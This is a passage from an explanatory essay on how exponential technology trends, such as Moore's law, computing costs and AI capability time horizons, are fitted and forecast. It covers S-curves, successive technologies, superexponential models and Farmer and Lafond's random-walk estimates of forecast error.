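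A smaller experiment gives more discouraging results. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* takes 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fitting program found no solution when the data stopped well before the midpoint or at the midpoint. When the data ran to 88 percent of the ceiling, the program's estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and at 95 percent they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

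The two results conflict less than they seem to. The blog's ranges include its most extreme simulated runs, while under the rule of thumb, one forecast in ten can still miss by more than 20 percent. The errors in the blog's simulations also have a fixed size, so at the left end of the curve, where the true value is 0.007, a typical error is seven times that value. More points from the same stretch help only partly. One reader repeated the exercise with 10,000 points from the left tail and could estimate the growth rate well, but the ceiling and midpoint remained uncertain.

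Knowing something about the mechanism should help, and Sandberg and colleagues try to show this with five noisy points from before the midpoint of an S-curve. The true ceiling was 1, and their average estimate of it was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew the growth rate. But before seeing any data, they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so an estimate that ignored the data would have been right on average. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that knowing the mechanism helps.

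Modis, who has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone, reports the same bias towards low ceilings. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) says that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data permit. He compensates by running several fits with different weights on the points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He also says that an S-curve should describe something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, a condition many users skip. Sales of a new product in a market of known size meet this condition, but it is much less clear what limited resource the transistors on a chip would be competing for.

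### Good fits and convenient dates

People who defend an exponential trend often point to how well it fits. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the misses) / (variance of the data).

When a quantity has grown a great deal, its values vary so much on a logarithmic chart that almost any steadily rising line fitted to them has an R² close to 1. If a quantity doubles every two years for thirty years, a fit with an R² of 0.98 can still miss a typical point by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. That is far more than the 10 percent difference between an exponential and an S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling.

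A straight line can closely fit the logarithms of data from an S-curve. If a logistic curve takes twenty years to climb from 0.1 percent of its ceiling to the midpoint, a line fitted to the logarithms of error-free data from that period has an R² of 0.997, even though the proportional growth rate has halved by the end. A close fit over decades also does not guarantee that a trend will continue. Koomey's law, the long doubling of computations per unit of energy, fitted well before growth slowed, as the section on where Moore's law has slowed describes.

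R² is an equally poor guide for someone who wants to show a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reanalysed the time horizons that METR, which evaluates AI models, had measured for 15 leading models. METR's exponential had an R² of 0.98. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the same data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which was already in the past. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential.

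That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the time horizon itself, while METR had minimised errors in its logarithm. In the original units, the few latest models have by far the longest horizons, so their errors dominate the total. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues offered their curve as a plausible alternative and wrote that the data alone could not rule out either shape. Astral Codex Ten points out that the next model released was already above the S-curve.

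A forecaster can also influence the result by choosing the dates. Any smooth curve looks straight on a logarithmic chart over a short enough period, and someone who tries several starting years can pick the one that gives the neatest line or the most convenient slope, as with Intel's processors. For AI time horizons, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months) and about tenfold a year more recently (doubling every 3.6 months). Over two years, the earlier rate gives a ninefold increase and the more recent rate a hundredfold increase.

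A better test is to fit each candidate curve to the early data only and score it on the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for eight curves and four measures of AI capability, scoring each curve mainly on the six months after the data it was fitted to. On three of the measures, a pair of separate straight lines performed best, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The study is good evidence that progress had sped up. Because it was looking for acceleration, none of its eight curves has a ceiling, so it is little help in judging where progress might level off.

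All these tests are harder if the errors are not independent. In the random-walk model, which the section on past forecasts uses, a bad year lowers every later value, so a run of points below the trend can look like the start of a bend.

### Three kinds of slowdown

When growth has clearly slowed, it may be approaching a ceiling, it may have settled at a lower exponential rate, or its rate may be falling gradually with no ceiling in sight. People often treat any slowdown as proof of an S-curve, but the three cases lead to very different futures.

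Suppose a quantity used to double every two years and now grows at a rate that would double it in four years. The table shows its future size in each case as a multiple of its size today, with the old trend for comparison.

| What happens from now on | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic levelling off, with today as the midpoint | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Doubling time lengthens by 0.2 years every year | 4.1 | 11 |
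| Doubling time stays at four years | 5.7 | 32 |
| Old trend resumes, doubling every two years | 32 | about 1,000 |

Exponential growth that slows may stop, continue at a lower exponential rate, or keep slowing gradually. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. In 1975 Moore revised his forecast to a lower exponential rate, and anyone who thought that bend meant a ceiling was near would have failed to predict decades of growth. The growth rate of the United States population has fallen gradually, from 35 percent in the 1790s to 21 percent in the 1900s and 13 percent in the 1990s, and the population is still growing.

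Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, faced this ambiguity during Spain's first wave of COVID-19. In their model, a lockdown bends the curve of active cases downwards even if it is too weak to end the outbreak, in which case cases keep growing exponentially, but more slowly. They fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending. The fit gave a 26 percent chance that the measures then in force would bring cases to a peak and a 74 percent chance that they would only slow the spread. Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April.

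Better data would have helped only in part. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data from an outbreak that the lockdown failed to control. The fit now put the chance of control at only 3 percent, but the range of possible case numbers still widened very quickly. Epidemics are an extreme case because policy changes while the forecast is running, but chip makers also respond to a slowdown, by spending more or switching to another technique.

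### When an S-curve is right and its ceiling is wrong

American census figures show the uses and limits of an S-curve in forecasting. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed published a logistic curve fitted to the counts from 1790 to 1910. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compares the curve with the next three censuses. It was 1.6 percent too high in 1920, 0.3 percent too low in 1930 and 3.7 percent too high in 1940, an accuracy that few thirty-year forecasts match.

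Pearl and Reed's curve had a ceiling of 197 million people, 2.1 times the population of 1910, and its midpoint fell in 1914, four years after the last count they used. This fits the pattern that Sandberg and colleagues describe, with a midpoint near the present and a ceiling near twice the current level. After the curve missed the 1940 count, Pearl and colleagues fitted a new one with a lower ceiling of 184 million, and remarked that both curves fitted all 16 censuses very well. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, the population passed 200 million in 1968. By 2000 it was 281 million, about 50% more than the 185 million on the original curve. A logistic fitted to the counts up to 2000, in *U.S. Population Data*, has a ceiling of 443 million.

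A plain exponential would still have done worse than Pearl and Reed's curve. The population grew eightfold between 1790 and 1860. At that pace, two more seventy-year periods would have brought it to about 2 billion in 2000, seven times the actual number. Even at the slower rate of 1900 to 1910, it would have reached 512 million by 2000. Pearl and Reed were right that growth would keep slowing, but they mistakenly treated the ceiling as something they had measured.

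The slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve is true of anything that depends on finite resources, but it doesn't help predict when growth will slow. Astral Codex Ten cites the *World Energy Outlook*, which kept forecasting that yearly additions of solar power would level off, even as those additions kept growing. In the discussion under the post *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, one commenter objects that people who draw such curves tend to put the present at the halfway point, which leaves room only for a doubling. If the present is really at the 1 percent mark, a hundredfold increase is still possible.

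In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) tries to limit how much growth can remain in a trend that still looks exponential. When an S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent above it, a gap he considers hard to overlook. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore be below that level. He adds that a process at less than 10 percent of its final size cannot have a very serious impact on society. An important trend that still looks exponential must then be between 10 and 13 percent of its ceiling, with at most tenfold growth left.

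The 13 percent figure follows from the formula, although noisy data can hide a gap of that size. The 10 percent figure is only an assertion, and chips are a counterexample. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had about 0.14 percent as many transistors as the largest chips of 2017, yet computers had already changed offices, banking and communication by 2000. Without the lower limit, the argument gives no maximum for the growth that remains.

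Even a rough estimate of the ceiling from outside the data is much more useful than a fit to the early points. While a quantity is still far below its ceiling, multiplying the ceiling by ten delays the midpoint by only 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years if the quantity doubles every two years. Someone who knows the physical limit to within a factor of ten can therefore date the slowdown to within several years, which no such fit could do. Moore's 1965 estimate of the room on a wafer was this kind of calculation, although it covered only the years to 1975.

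## Successive S-curves and growth faster than exponential

A ceiling applies to one technology, and engineers can switch to another before they reach it. If the new technology starts growing before the old one levels off, total performance can keep rising at a steady exponential rate even though each technology follows an S-curve. People who extrapolate computing far into the future therefore often concede that Moore's law must end but argue that something else will take over.

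### How three S-curves add up to a straight line

Suppose three technologies follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 units, and reach their midpoints in years 10, 20 and 30. Each initially grows a hundredfold per decade. The table compares their sum with an exponential that grows tenfold per decade.

| Year | First | Second | Third | Sum | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
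| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 19 | 19 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 9.9 | 70 | 61 |
| 25 | 10 | 91 | 91 | 192 | 193 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 609 | 609 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 909 | 1,019 | 1,926 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 990 | 1,100 | 6,090 |

From year 10 to year 30 the sum stays within 15 percent of the exponential. Then the sum flattens, because there is no fourth technology, and by year 40 the exponential is 5.5 times too high.

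The line is straight only because each ceiling is ten times the last and the midpoints are ten years apart. A fourth technology with a ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint in year 40 would bring that year's sum to 6,100, back on the trend. If the same technology came ten years later, the sum would be about 1,200 in year 40 and a tenth of the trend in year 50. So a forecaster who expects the line to continue is assuming that a successor with a high enough ceiling will arrive on time.

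Adding the curves makes sense for a total, such as all the computing power in use, but a record, such as the densest chip of the year, depends only on the best technology. The best of the three reaches 5, 9.1, 50, 91 and 500 in years 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so growth over five years alternates between less than twofold and more than fivefold. On a logarithmic chart, this looks like a staircase along the same line.

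### Six waves in chip density

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) looked for such a staircase in transistor density. They used density rather than transistor count because a manufacturer can also raise the count by making a larger chip. Their data cover the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel. Intel stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014.

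Transistor density grew more slowly than the number of transistors per chip because chips also got larger. In the later part of the record, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 25 months, or 0.48 times a year, and chip area doubled every 8.3 years, or 0.12 times a year. That leaves 0.36 doublings a year for density, or one every 33 months, which is also the rate Burg and Ausubel got by fitting density directly.

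They compared three models using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), for which lower scores are better. A closer fit lowers the score, and each adjustable parameter raises it.

| Model of density | Adjustable numbers | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with one change of rate | 4, plus the date of the change | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | 6 | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | 18 | −46 |

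The six waves have midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. The ceilings climb from about 18 transistors per square millimetre in the first wave to nearly 10 million in the last. (The published table gives a last ceiling a thousand times higher, but that lies outside its own confidence interval and is evidently a misprint.)

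The study gives good evidence that density did not grow at two constant rates. The exponential model is too low for every year after 1999, and its errors are correlated rather than random. The evidence for exactly six waves is much weaker. Eighteen fitted numbers are a lot for a record with at most 55 yearly points. The AICc penalises those numbers but not the search that settled on six waves. That search looked for a steep rise over three points followed by at least four nearly flat years, so the plateaus are partly a product of the method. Burg and Ausubel argue that estimating the timing directly from the data reduces overfitting, but doing so uses the same data twice. A better test would have fitted the waves to the years before, say, 1995 and then predicted the rest.

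Their list of inventions behind the waves does not settle the matter either, because chip-making has produced so many inventions that at least one falls near almost any date. They link the first wave to the planar transistor, the second to the type of transistor now standard on chips, and the sixth, tentatively, to printing with deep ultraviolet light. They do not explicitly link the fourth to any invention.

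Burg and Ausubel concluded that another wave was due. They then made what they call "a speculative leap" and fitted an S-curve through the six midpoints, which suggested that density would level off after one or two more waves. Density has since gone far beyond the sixth wave's ceiling. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for AI, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. This could be the seventh wave, or the sixth ceiling could have been about ten times too low, and because the model fits either explanation, it is not much use for forecasting.

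### Kurzweil's five technologies

The best-known argument from succession, Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), covers the whole twentieth century. It plots the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, which used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve until the next one replaces it, and that Moore's law describes only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

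The price-performance of computing curved upward even on a logarithmic chart. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

He also gave a reason for it, which is that better computers help engineers design the next ones. In his model, computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about building computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. So

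dW/dt = c × W,

which makes W, and therefore V, grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = c × e^(gt) × W, and its solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(c/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

a true double exponential. (The formula printed in the essay is slightly different and makes the growth rate rise only in a straight line, but the conclusion does follow from the assumptions.)

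The weak assumption is that every unit of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge. If discoveries get harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, then dW/dt = c × √W. The feedback remains, but W eventually grows only as the square of time rather than exponentially. The model also contains no physical limit. Kurzweil accepts that limits exist but expects them to matter only after this century.

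The formula he fitted to the data can be checked against later years. It gives

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11),

where x is the number of centuries since 1900. Its doubling time shrinks from 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2020, and it predicts about a 150-fold improvement between 2015 and 2022. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the cost of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Over the same seven years their trend gives a 3.7-fold improvement, a doubling every 44 months. The comparison is a little hard on Kurzweil, who assumed that computers would move to a cheaper, specialised kind of calculation, while the GPU figures hold numerical precision fixed. Still, the doubling time was supposed to keep shrinking, and it grew.

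### Chips, systems and buyers

Feedback between computers and their designers could explain a long run of successions. Progress can also lead to further progress at three levels: the chip, the whole computer system and the people who adopt it.

Engineers can double the number of components in a given area of a chip by shrinking each dimension to about 71 percent (the square root of one half) of its former size. They can repeat this because a chip, unlike a car, consists of vast numbers of nearly identical parts. No similar rule exists for making a car's engine twice as efficient every two years.

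Faster chips help only if the rest of the system keeps up. When clock speeds stalled in the 2000s, manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on one chip. If a fraction p of a task has to run one step at a time, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n cores as

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n).

If p, the share of the work that must run serially, is 10 percent, a hundred cores make the task 9.2 times as fast, and adding more can never make it more than ten times as fast. But many users with more cores take on larger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. If the parallel part of the work grows with the number of cores, n, Gustafson's law gives a speedup of p + (1 − p)n, which is about 90 with a hundred cores. A trend that seems to have reached its limit can therefore continue if people change what they compute.

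Finally, enough people have to buy the result. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) quotes an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, so sales have to grow quickly to pay for it. Adoption of any one product follows an S-curve, speeding up as early users persuade others and slowing as the market fills up. Companies therefore have a strong motive to move to a new technology before sales of the old one flatten.

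This account explains why firms look for successors and adopt good ones quickly, but not why a good successor should exist. It also implies that growth depends on all three levels keeping pace at once. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of doing so over the next decade, the chance that all three would keep pace would be 73 percent.

### How the dates produce acceleration

Like Kurzweil, Nordhaus found growth faster than exponential. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. He measured each device's speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. Because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, he linked several: addition times for the early devices, formulas based on speed and memory for the first computers, and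 standard test programs for recent ones.

Nordhaus checked the result directly because errors could build up across so many links. He had a 1.7-gigahertz computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and found that it was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The figure from the linked index was 410 billion.

The table shows how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell in each period.

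| Period | Yearly fall in the logarithm of cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.006 | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 14 months |

Over the whole period, growth was much faster than exponential, but nearly all of the acceleration comes from one break, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944. The growth rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The early data are rough, with estimates for some machines differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to obscure the break.

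That fits poorly with a succession of S-curves that starts in 1890. A doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 would have multiplied price-performance by about 10,000. Nordhaus estimates that the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the computing capability of a skilled clerk. The largest change in this record came in the middle of a world war, although the blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) claims that the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend.

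Different start and end dates give different verdicts:

- From 1850 to 2006, growth speeds up enormously.
- From 1945 to 1985, it slows down in every decade.
- From 1945 to 2006, it speeds up again, with costs falling 37 percent a year before 1980 and 64 percent a year afterwards, as logarithmic rates.
- From 1985 to 2006, it slows slightly.

Someone studying the second of these periods in 1985 would have had forty years of evidence that a ceiling was approaching, but the fastest decade in the record was about to begin.

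A later end date reverses the result once more. Coyle and Hampton followed the cost of computing on ordinary processors to 2022, averaging four standard tests. The halving time was 19 months in 2000–2005, 40 months in 2005–2015 and about 21 years in 2015–2022. The last figure is so long partly because costs rose on one test, but even on the test that improved most, costs took almost six years to halve. These figures cover the price of processors, not of whole computers, so they do not continue the table above exactly, but they clearly show that costs were falling more slowly.

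Nagy and colleagues used a more formal method on six measures: data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each with and without its cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting points, allowed for correlated errors and fitted the curve

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes a plain exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years every year until it reaches zero, when the curve goes to infinity. With λ at −0.05, for instance, a doubling time of two years would reach zero in 58 years. In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so the researchers rejected the plain exponential.

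An infinite value is physically impossible, so even if this curve fit the past perfectly, the trend would have to break. But the data do not single out this curve. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and an exponential with one change of rate. The exponential with one change of rate scored better than the smoothly accelerating curve on five of the six measures, but the margins were too small to decide between them. The candidates nearly coincide over the years with data and then, in the study's words, "diverge wildly".

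A single jump in the growth rate in the 1940s gives no reason to expect another, while smooth acceleration implies that growth will be faster next decade than in this one. Nagy and colleagues note that a model with two rates is also unsatisfying, because if the rate has changed once it may change again. They repeat a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

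### Whether a successor will arrive

Kurzweil counts at least four occasions on which a new computing technology took over. Even taken at face value, this record falls well short of guaranteeing further takeovers. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. After s successes and no failures, with nothing else known, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(s + 2). Four successes give 5/6, or 83 percent. The chance of three more takeovers in a row is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8, or 63 percent.

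The list of computing technologies has the same selection problem as Moore's law itself. People drew it up after they knew that computing had kept improving, and nobody would cite it if the third technology on it had failed. The list is therefore weak evidence of how often successors arrive in general. Before the airspeed record stopped rising, an observer could have made the same argument from the generations of aircraft engines.

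A similar problem arises if people decide which fields count as information technology partly by how fast they have grown, because the rule that information technology improves exponentially then cannot be proved wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* agrees that exponential trends in technology are surprisingly common. But it also quotes a claim that "almost every component of medicine is now an information technology" and is therefore on an exponential path, and it cites a book that says batteries have progressed more slowly because they are chemical devices, not digital ones.

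Even the number of past successions is uncertain. Nordhaus divides the same history into seven stages, including hand calculation. His relay machines all date from 1939 to 1944, when electromechanical and vacuum-tube machines were also in use. Burg and Ausubel find six waves within chips alone, which Kurzweil counts as one technology. An analyst can therefore count four successions or more than ten in the same hundred years.

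The dates of the successions also don't match the changes in the rate of growth. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, and the slowest postwar decade followed soon after. The fastest decade, 1985–1995, involved no change of technology in Kurzweil's sense. Nordhaus notes that the gains of the last three decades came from improving a single design, a stored-program computer built around descendants of Intel's first microprocessor. He could not explain the earlier slowdown.

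A forecaster has better grounds for expecting a takeover when the successor is already growing. In the example of three S-curves, the third technology supplies 14 percent of the total when the second is at its midpoint, so forecasters can measure its growth before anyone has to rely on it. GPUs were in roughly this position in the 2010s. Coyle and Hampton combined them with ordinary processors in a single cost index, but had no data on how much computing each did. When they assumed that the GPU share started at 1 percent in 2006 and grew by 10 percent a year, the cost of computing took about 16 years to halve after 2015. With growth of 30 percent a year, reaching about half of computing by 2022, the halving time was 44 months, close to the 40 months of the previous decade. On the second assumption, GPUs kept the trend going, but at less than half the speed of 2000–2005.

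## How far forecasts from past trends have missed

The data often can't show whether a trend is an early S-curve or whether a successor technology will extend it, but measuring how wrong trend forecasts usually are is easier. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured this using thousands of hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date and checked against what followed. They covered the costs of dozens of technologies, from transistors to milk, and looked for a formula that gives the likely size of an error in advance.

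Cost trends differ greatly. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. A sceptic could ask why coal should not suddenly become much cheaper, or solar more expensive. Farmer and Lafond's answer depends on how often such reversals have spoiled past forecasts.

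### Why shocks accumulate

People usually extrapolate a cost by fitting a straight line to its logarithm:

log cost in year t = a + μt + error.

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, which is negative when costs fall. The standard method treats the errors as independent, so an error in one year has no effect on the next, and the cost soon returns to the trend line.

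Farmer and Lafond start from last year's cost instead:

log cost in year t = log cost in year t − 1 + μ + shock.

This model is a random walk with drift. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, measures how much the yearly change varies. The two equations describe the same straight line if there are no shocks, but shocks can move the random walk far from that line because each year's change starts from the previous year's value.

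Suppose a cost normally falls by 10 percent a year, and a shortage leaves it 20 percent higher than expected. A forecaster who fits a line to past costs expects the cost to return to that line next year. A forecaster who uses a random walk expects it to fall by 10 percent a year from the new, higher level, which raises every later forecast by 20 percent. Either could be right about a particular shortage, but Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average across their data, especially for the next few years.

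To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest log cost and add τ times the estimated drift. With a record of m yearly changes, the estimate is

drift = (latest log cost − log cost m years earlier) / m.

The years in between cancel out, so only the two end points matter. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- **Future shocks.** Each adds K² to the variance of the error, so τ years add K²τ.
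- **A wrong slope.** The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and adds K²τ²/m.

The total is

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Future shocks and uncertainty about the slope contribute equally to the error variance when the forecast covers as many years as the record. Over longer horizons, the slope contributes more. In 1965 Moore forecast ten years ahead from six years of growth, so by this formula uncertainty about the slope would account for five-eighths of the error variance. A longer record reduces that uncertainty, but future shocks would still cause errors even if the slope were known exactly.

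### 8,212 forecasts from the past

Most of the data came from a collection of cost records at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, using a statistical test at the 10 percent level. They classified 39 of these as chemicals, a category that included metals. Only four were electronic hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes.

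For each technology, the researchers took every year with at least five earlier yearly changes, estimated the drift and K from the last five, and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 hindcasts, and the main analysis used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead. They used only five changes because many of the series had just 15 or 20 points, and a short window allowed more tests. When they lengthened the window to as many as 16 changes, the errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts. This suggests that old data were still useful and that forecasters should use the longest record they have.

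Forecast errors are typically far larger for memory chips than for milk, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own K before pooling them. Because they also had to estimate K from five changes, the formula needs an extra factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles the expected squared error when m is 5.

The pooled errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The likely reason is that yearly changes are correlated, so a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next, the predicted errors closely matched the observed ones for forecasts three to twenty years ahead. For forecasts one and two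 years ahead, the predicted errors were somewhat too small, but by no more than chance could explain.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 for θ because it made the predicted errors match the actual ones in overall size, so that match does not test the model. It is more impressive that a single value worked for all horizons and that the errors also had the predicted distribution. But when they estimated θ from each series and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. They point out that such short series give poor estimates of θ. The drifts may also have changed at times. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their data and did not model them separately, so the higher value may partly make up for them. It is safest to treat 0.63 as an allowance for whatever the simple model leaves out.

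The forecasts showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

### A forecast band for transistors

The transistor is one of the 53 technologies. Over 37 yearly changes, the logarithm of its cost had a drift of −0.50, so the cost halved about every 17 months, and K was 0.24. Ten years ahead, the median forecast is a fall by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The standard deviation of the error is

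0.24 × √(10 + 10²/37) = 0.86.

A 95 percent forecast band extends 2.03 standard deviations on either side of the central forecast (slightly more than the usual 1.96, because K is an estimate). That is 1.73 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 5.7, so the cost should fall by a factor of between 26 and 840.

The correction for autocorrelation replaces τ + τ²/m in the formula with

[(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

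For transistors ten years ahead, this raises the value from 12.7 to 22.9 and widens the band to a factor of about 10 either way. If the same variation in yearly changes came from independent errors around a fitted line, the band would be only a factor of about 1.5 either way.

| Model | Band around the forecast | Fall in cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line, independent errors | 1.5-fold either way | 100- to 220-fold |
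| Random walk, independent shocks | 5.7-fold either way | 26- to 840-fold |
| Random walk, θ = 0.63 | 10-fold either way | 14- to 1,500-fold |

At this drift, a tenfold forecast error amounts to less than five years of progress. That is accurate enough for estimating roughly when transistors will reach a certain cost, but probably not for setting a particular year's budget.

### How long a slowdown can hide

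The same band shows how soon a forecaster could notice that a trend has slowed. Suppose the drift of transistor costs changes from −0.50 to −0.25 on the day of the forecast. The gap between the actual and the forecast logarithm then grows by 0.25 a year. At first the band widens faster than the gap, because its width grows roughly with the square root of time. The gap catches up when

0.25τ = 2.03 × 0.24 × √(τ + τ²/37),

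which happens after 4.2 years. By then transistors cost almost three times as much as forecast. With θ = 0.63 it takes 8.3 years, and the cost is eight times the forecast.

| Change in the rate of progress | Time to leave the band, independent shocks | Time to leave the band, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 1 year | 1 year |
| The rate halves | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| The rate falls by a quarter | 26 years | about 120 years |

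If the cost stops falling altogether, the change is visible almost at once, but a moderate slowdown can go unnoticed for decades. If the rate of decline drops by less than about a sixth, the cost never leaves even the narrower forecast band, because uncertainty about the original rate eventually widens the band faster than the gap between actual and forecast cost grows.

These times are also somewhat optimistic, because they mark when the expected cost reaches the edge of the band. At that date, random shocks would still keep the actual cost inside the band in about half of cases. If the rate halved and shocks were independent, a forecaster would have to wait about 14 years for a 90 percent chance of seeing the cost outside the band. Checking every year would catch some slowdowns sooner but also produce more false alarms.

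To notice a slowdown sooner, a forecaster needs evidence beyond the cost figures. In 1975, for example, Moore saw that one of his three sources of growth was nearly exhausted. A more sophisticated comparison of the cost figures would not help much because, if shocks are independent, checking whether the cost has left the band is equivalent to testing whether the average yearly change since the forecast differs significantly from the average before it.

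A band this wide does at least allow for moderate breaks in the trend. If the rate of cost decline halved five years into a ten-year forecast, the final cost would be about 3.5 times the median forecast, and both random-walk bands would still contain it. The range of outcomes can therefore be right even if the assumption of constant drift is wrong.

### Which technologies got into the test

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, a fifth of their collection, because their costs had not clearly fallen. Among them were crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year in their data. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at an earlier date would not have had. Someone who extended an early fall in one of these costs might have been badly wrong, and the hindcasts would not include that error.

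This matters more for the claim that technologies tend to keep improving than for the error formula, since a random walk can drift upwards or not at all. But nobody knows at the outset whether a new technology belongs with the 53 or the 13, so the published error rates are too low for a forecaster choosing among new technologies.

The collection is probably selective too. Its compilers mainly took whatever data they could find, and a product that failed early is unlikely to leave a long series of prices. When Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis on random halves of the data, the pattern of errors stayed the same. This shows that no small group of technologies was responsible for the result, but it can't correct for technologies whose prices were never recorded.

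Long series also dominate the count of hindcasts. A record of 79 yearly prices for American milk supplies 2,701 of the 8,212, or about a third. Giving each technology equal weight did not change the results much. But only five of the 53 technologies fell in cost faster than 12 percent a year on the logarithmic scale: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. These five account for about one hindcast in seven, so the study provides much more evidence about slow, steady improvement than about improvement at the speed of Moore's law.

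Fast improvers were also noisier. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across technologies is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost).

They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. Investors may accept more risk for faster progress, or fast progress may amplify fluctuations. Either way, rapid improvement does not make a trend easier to forecast.

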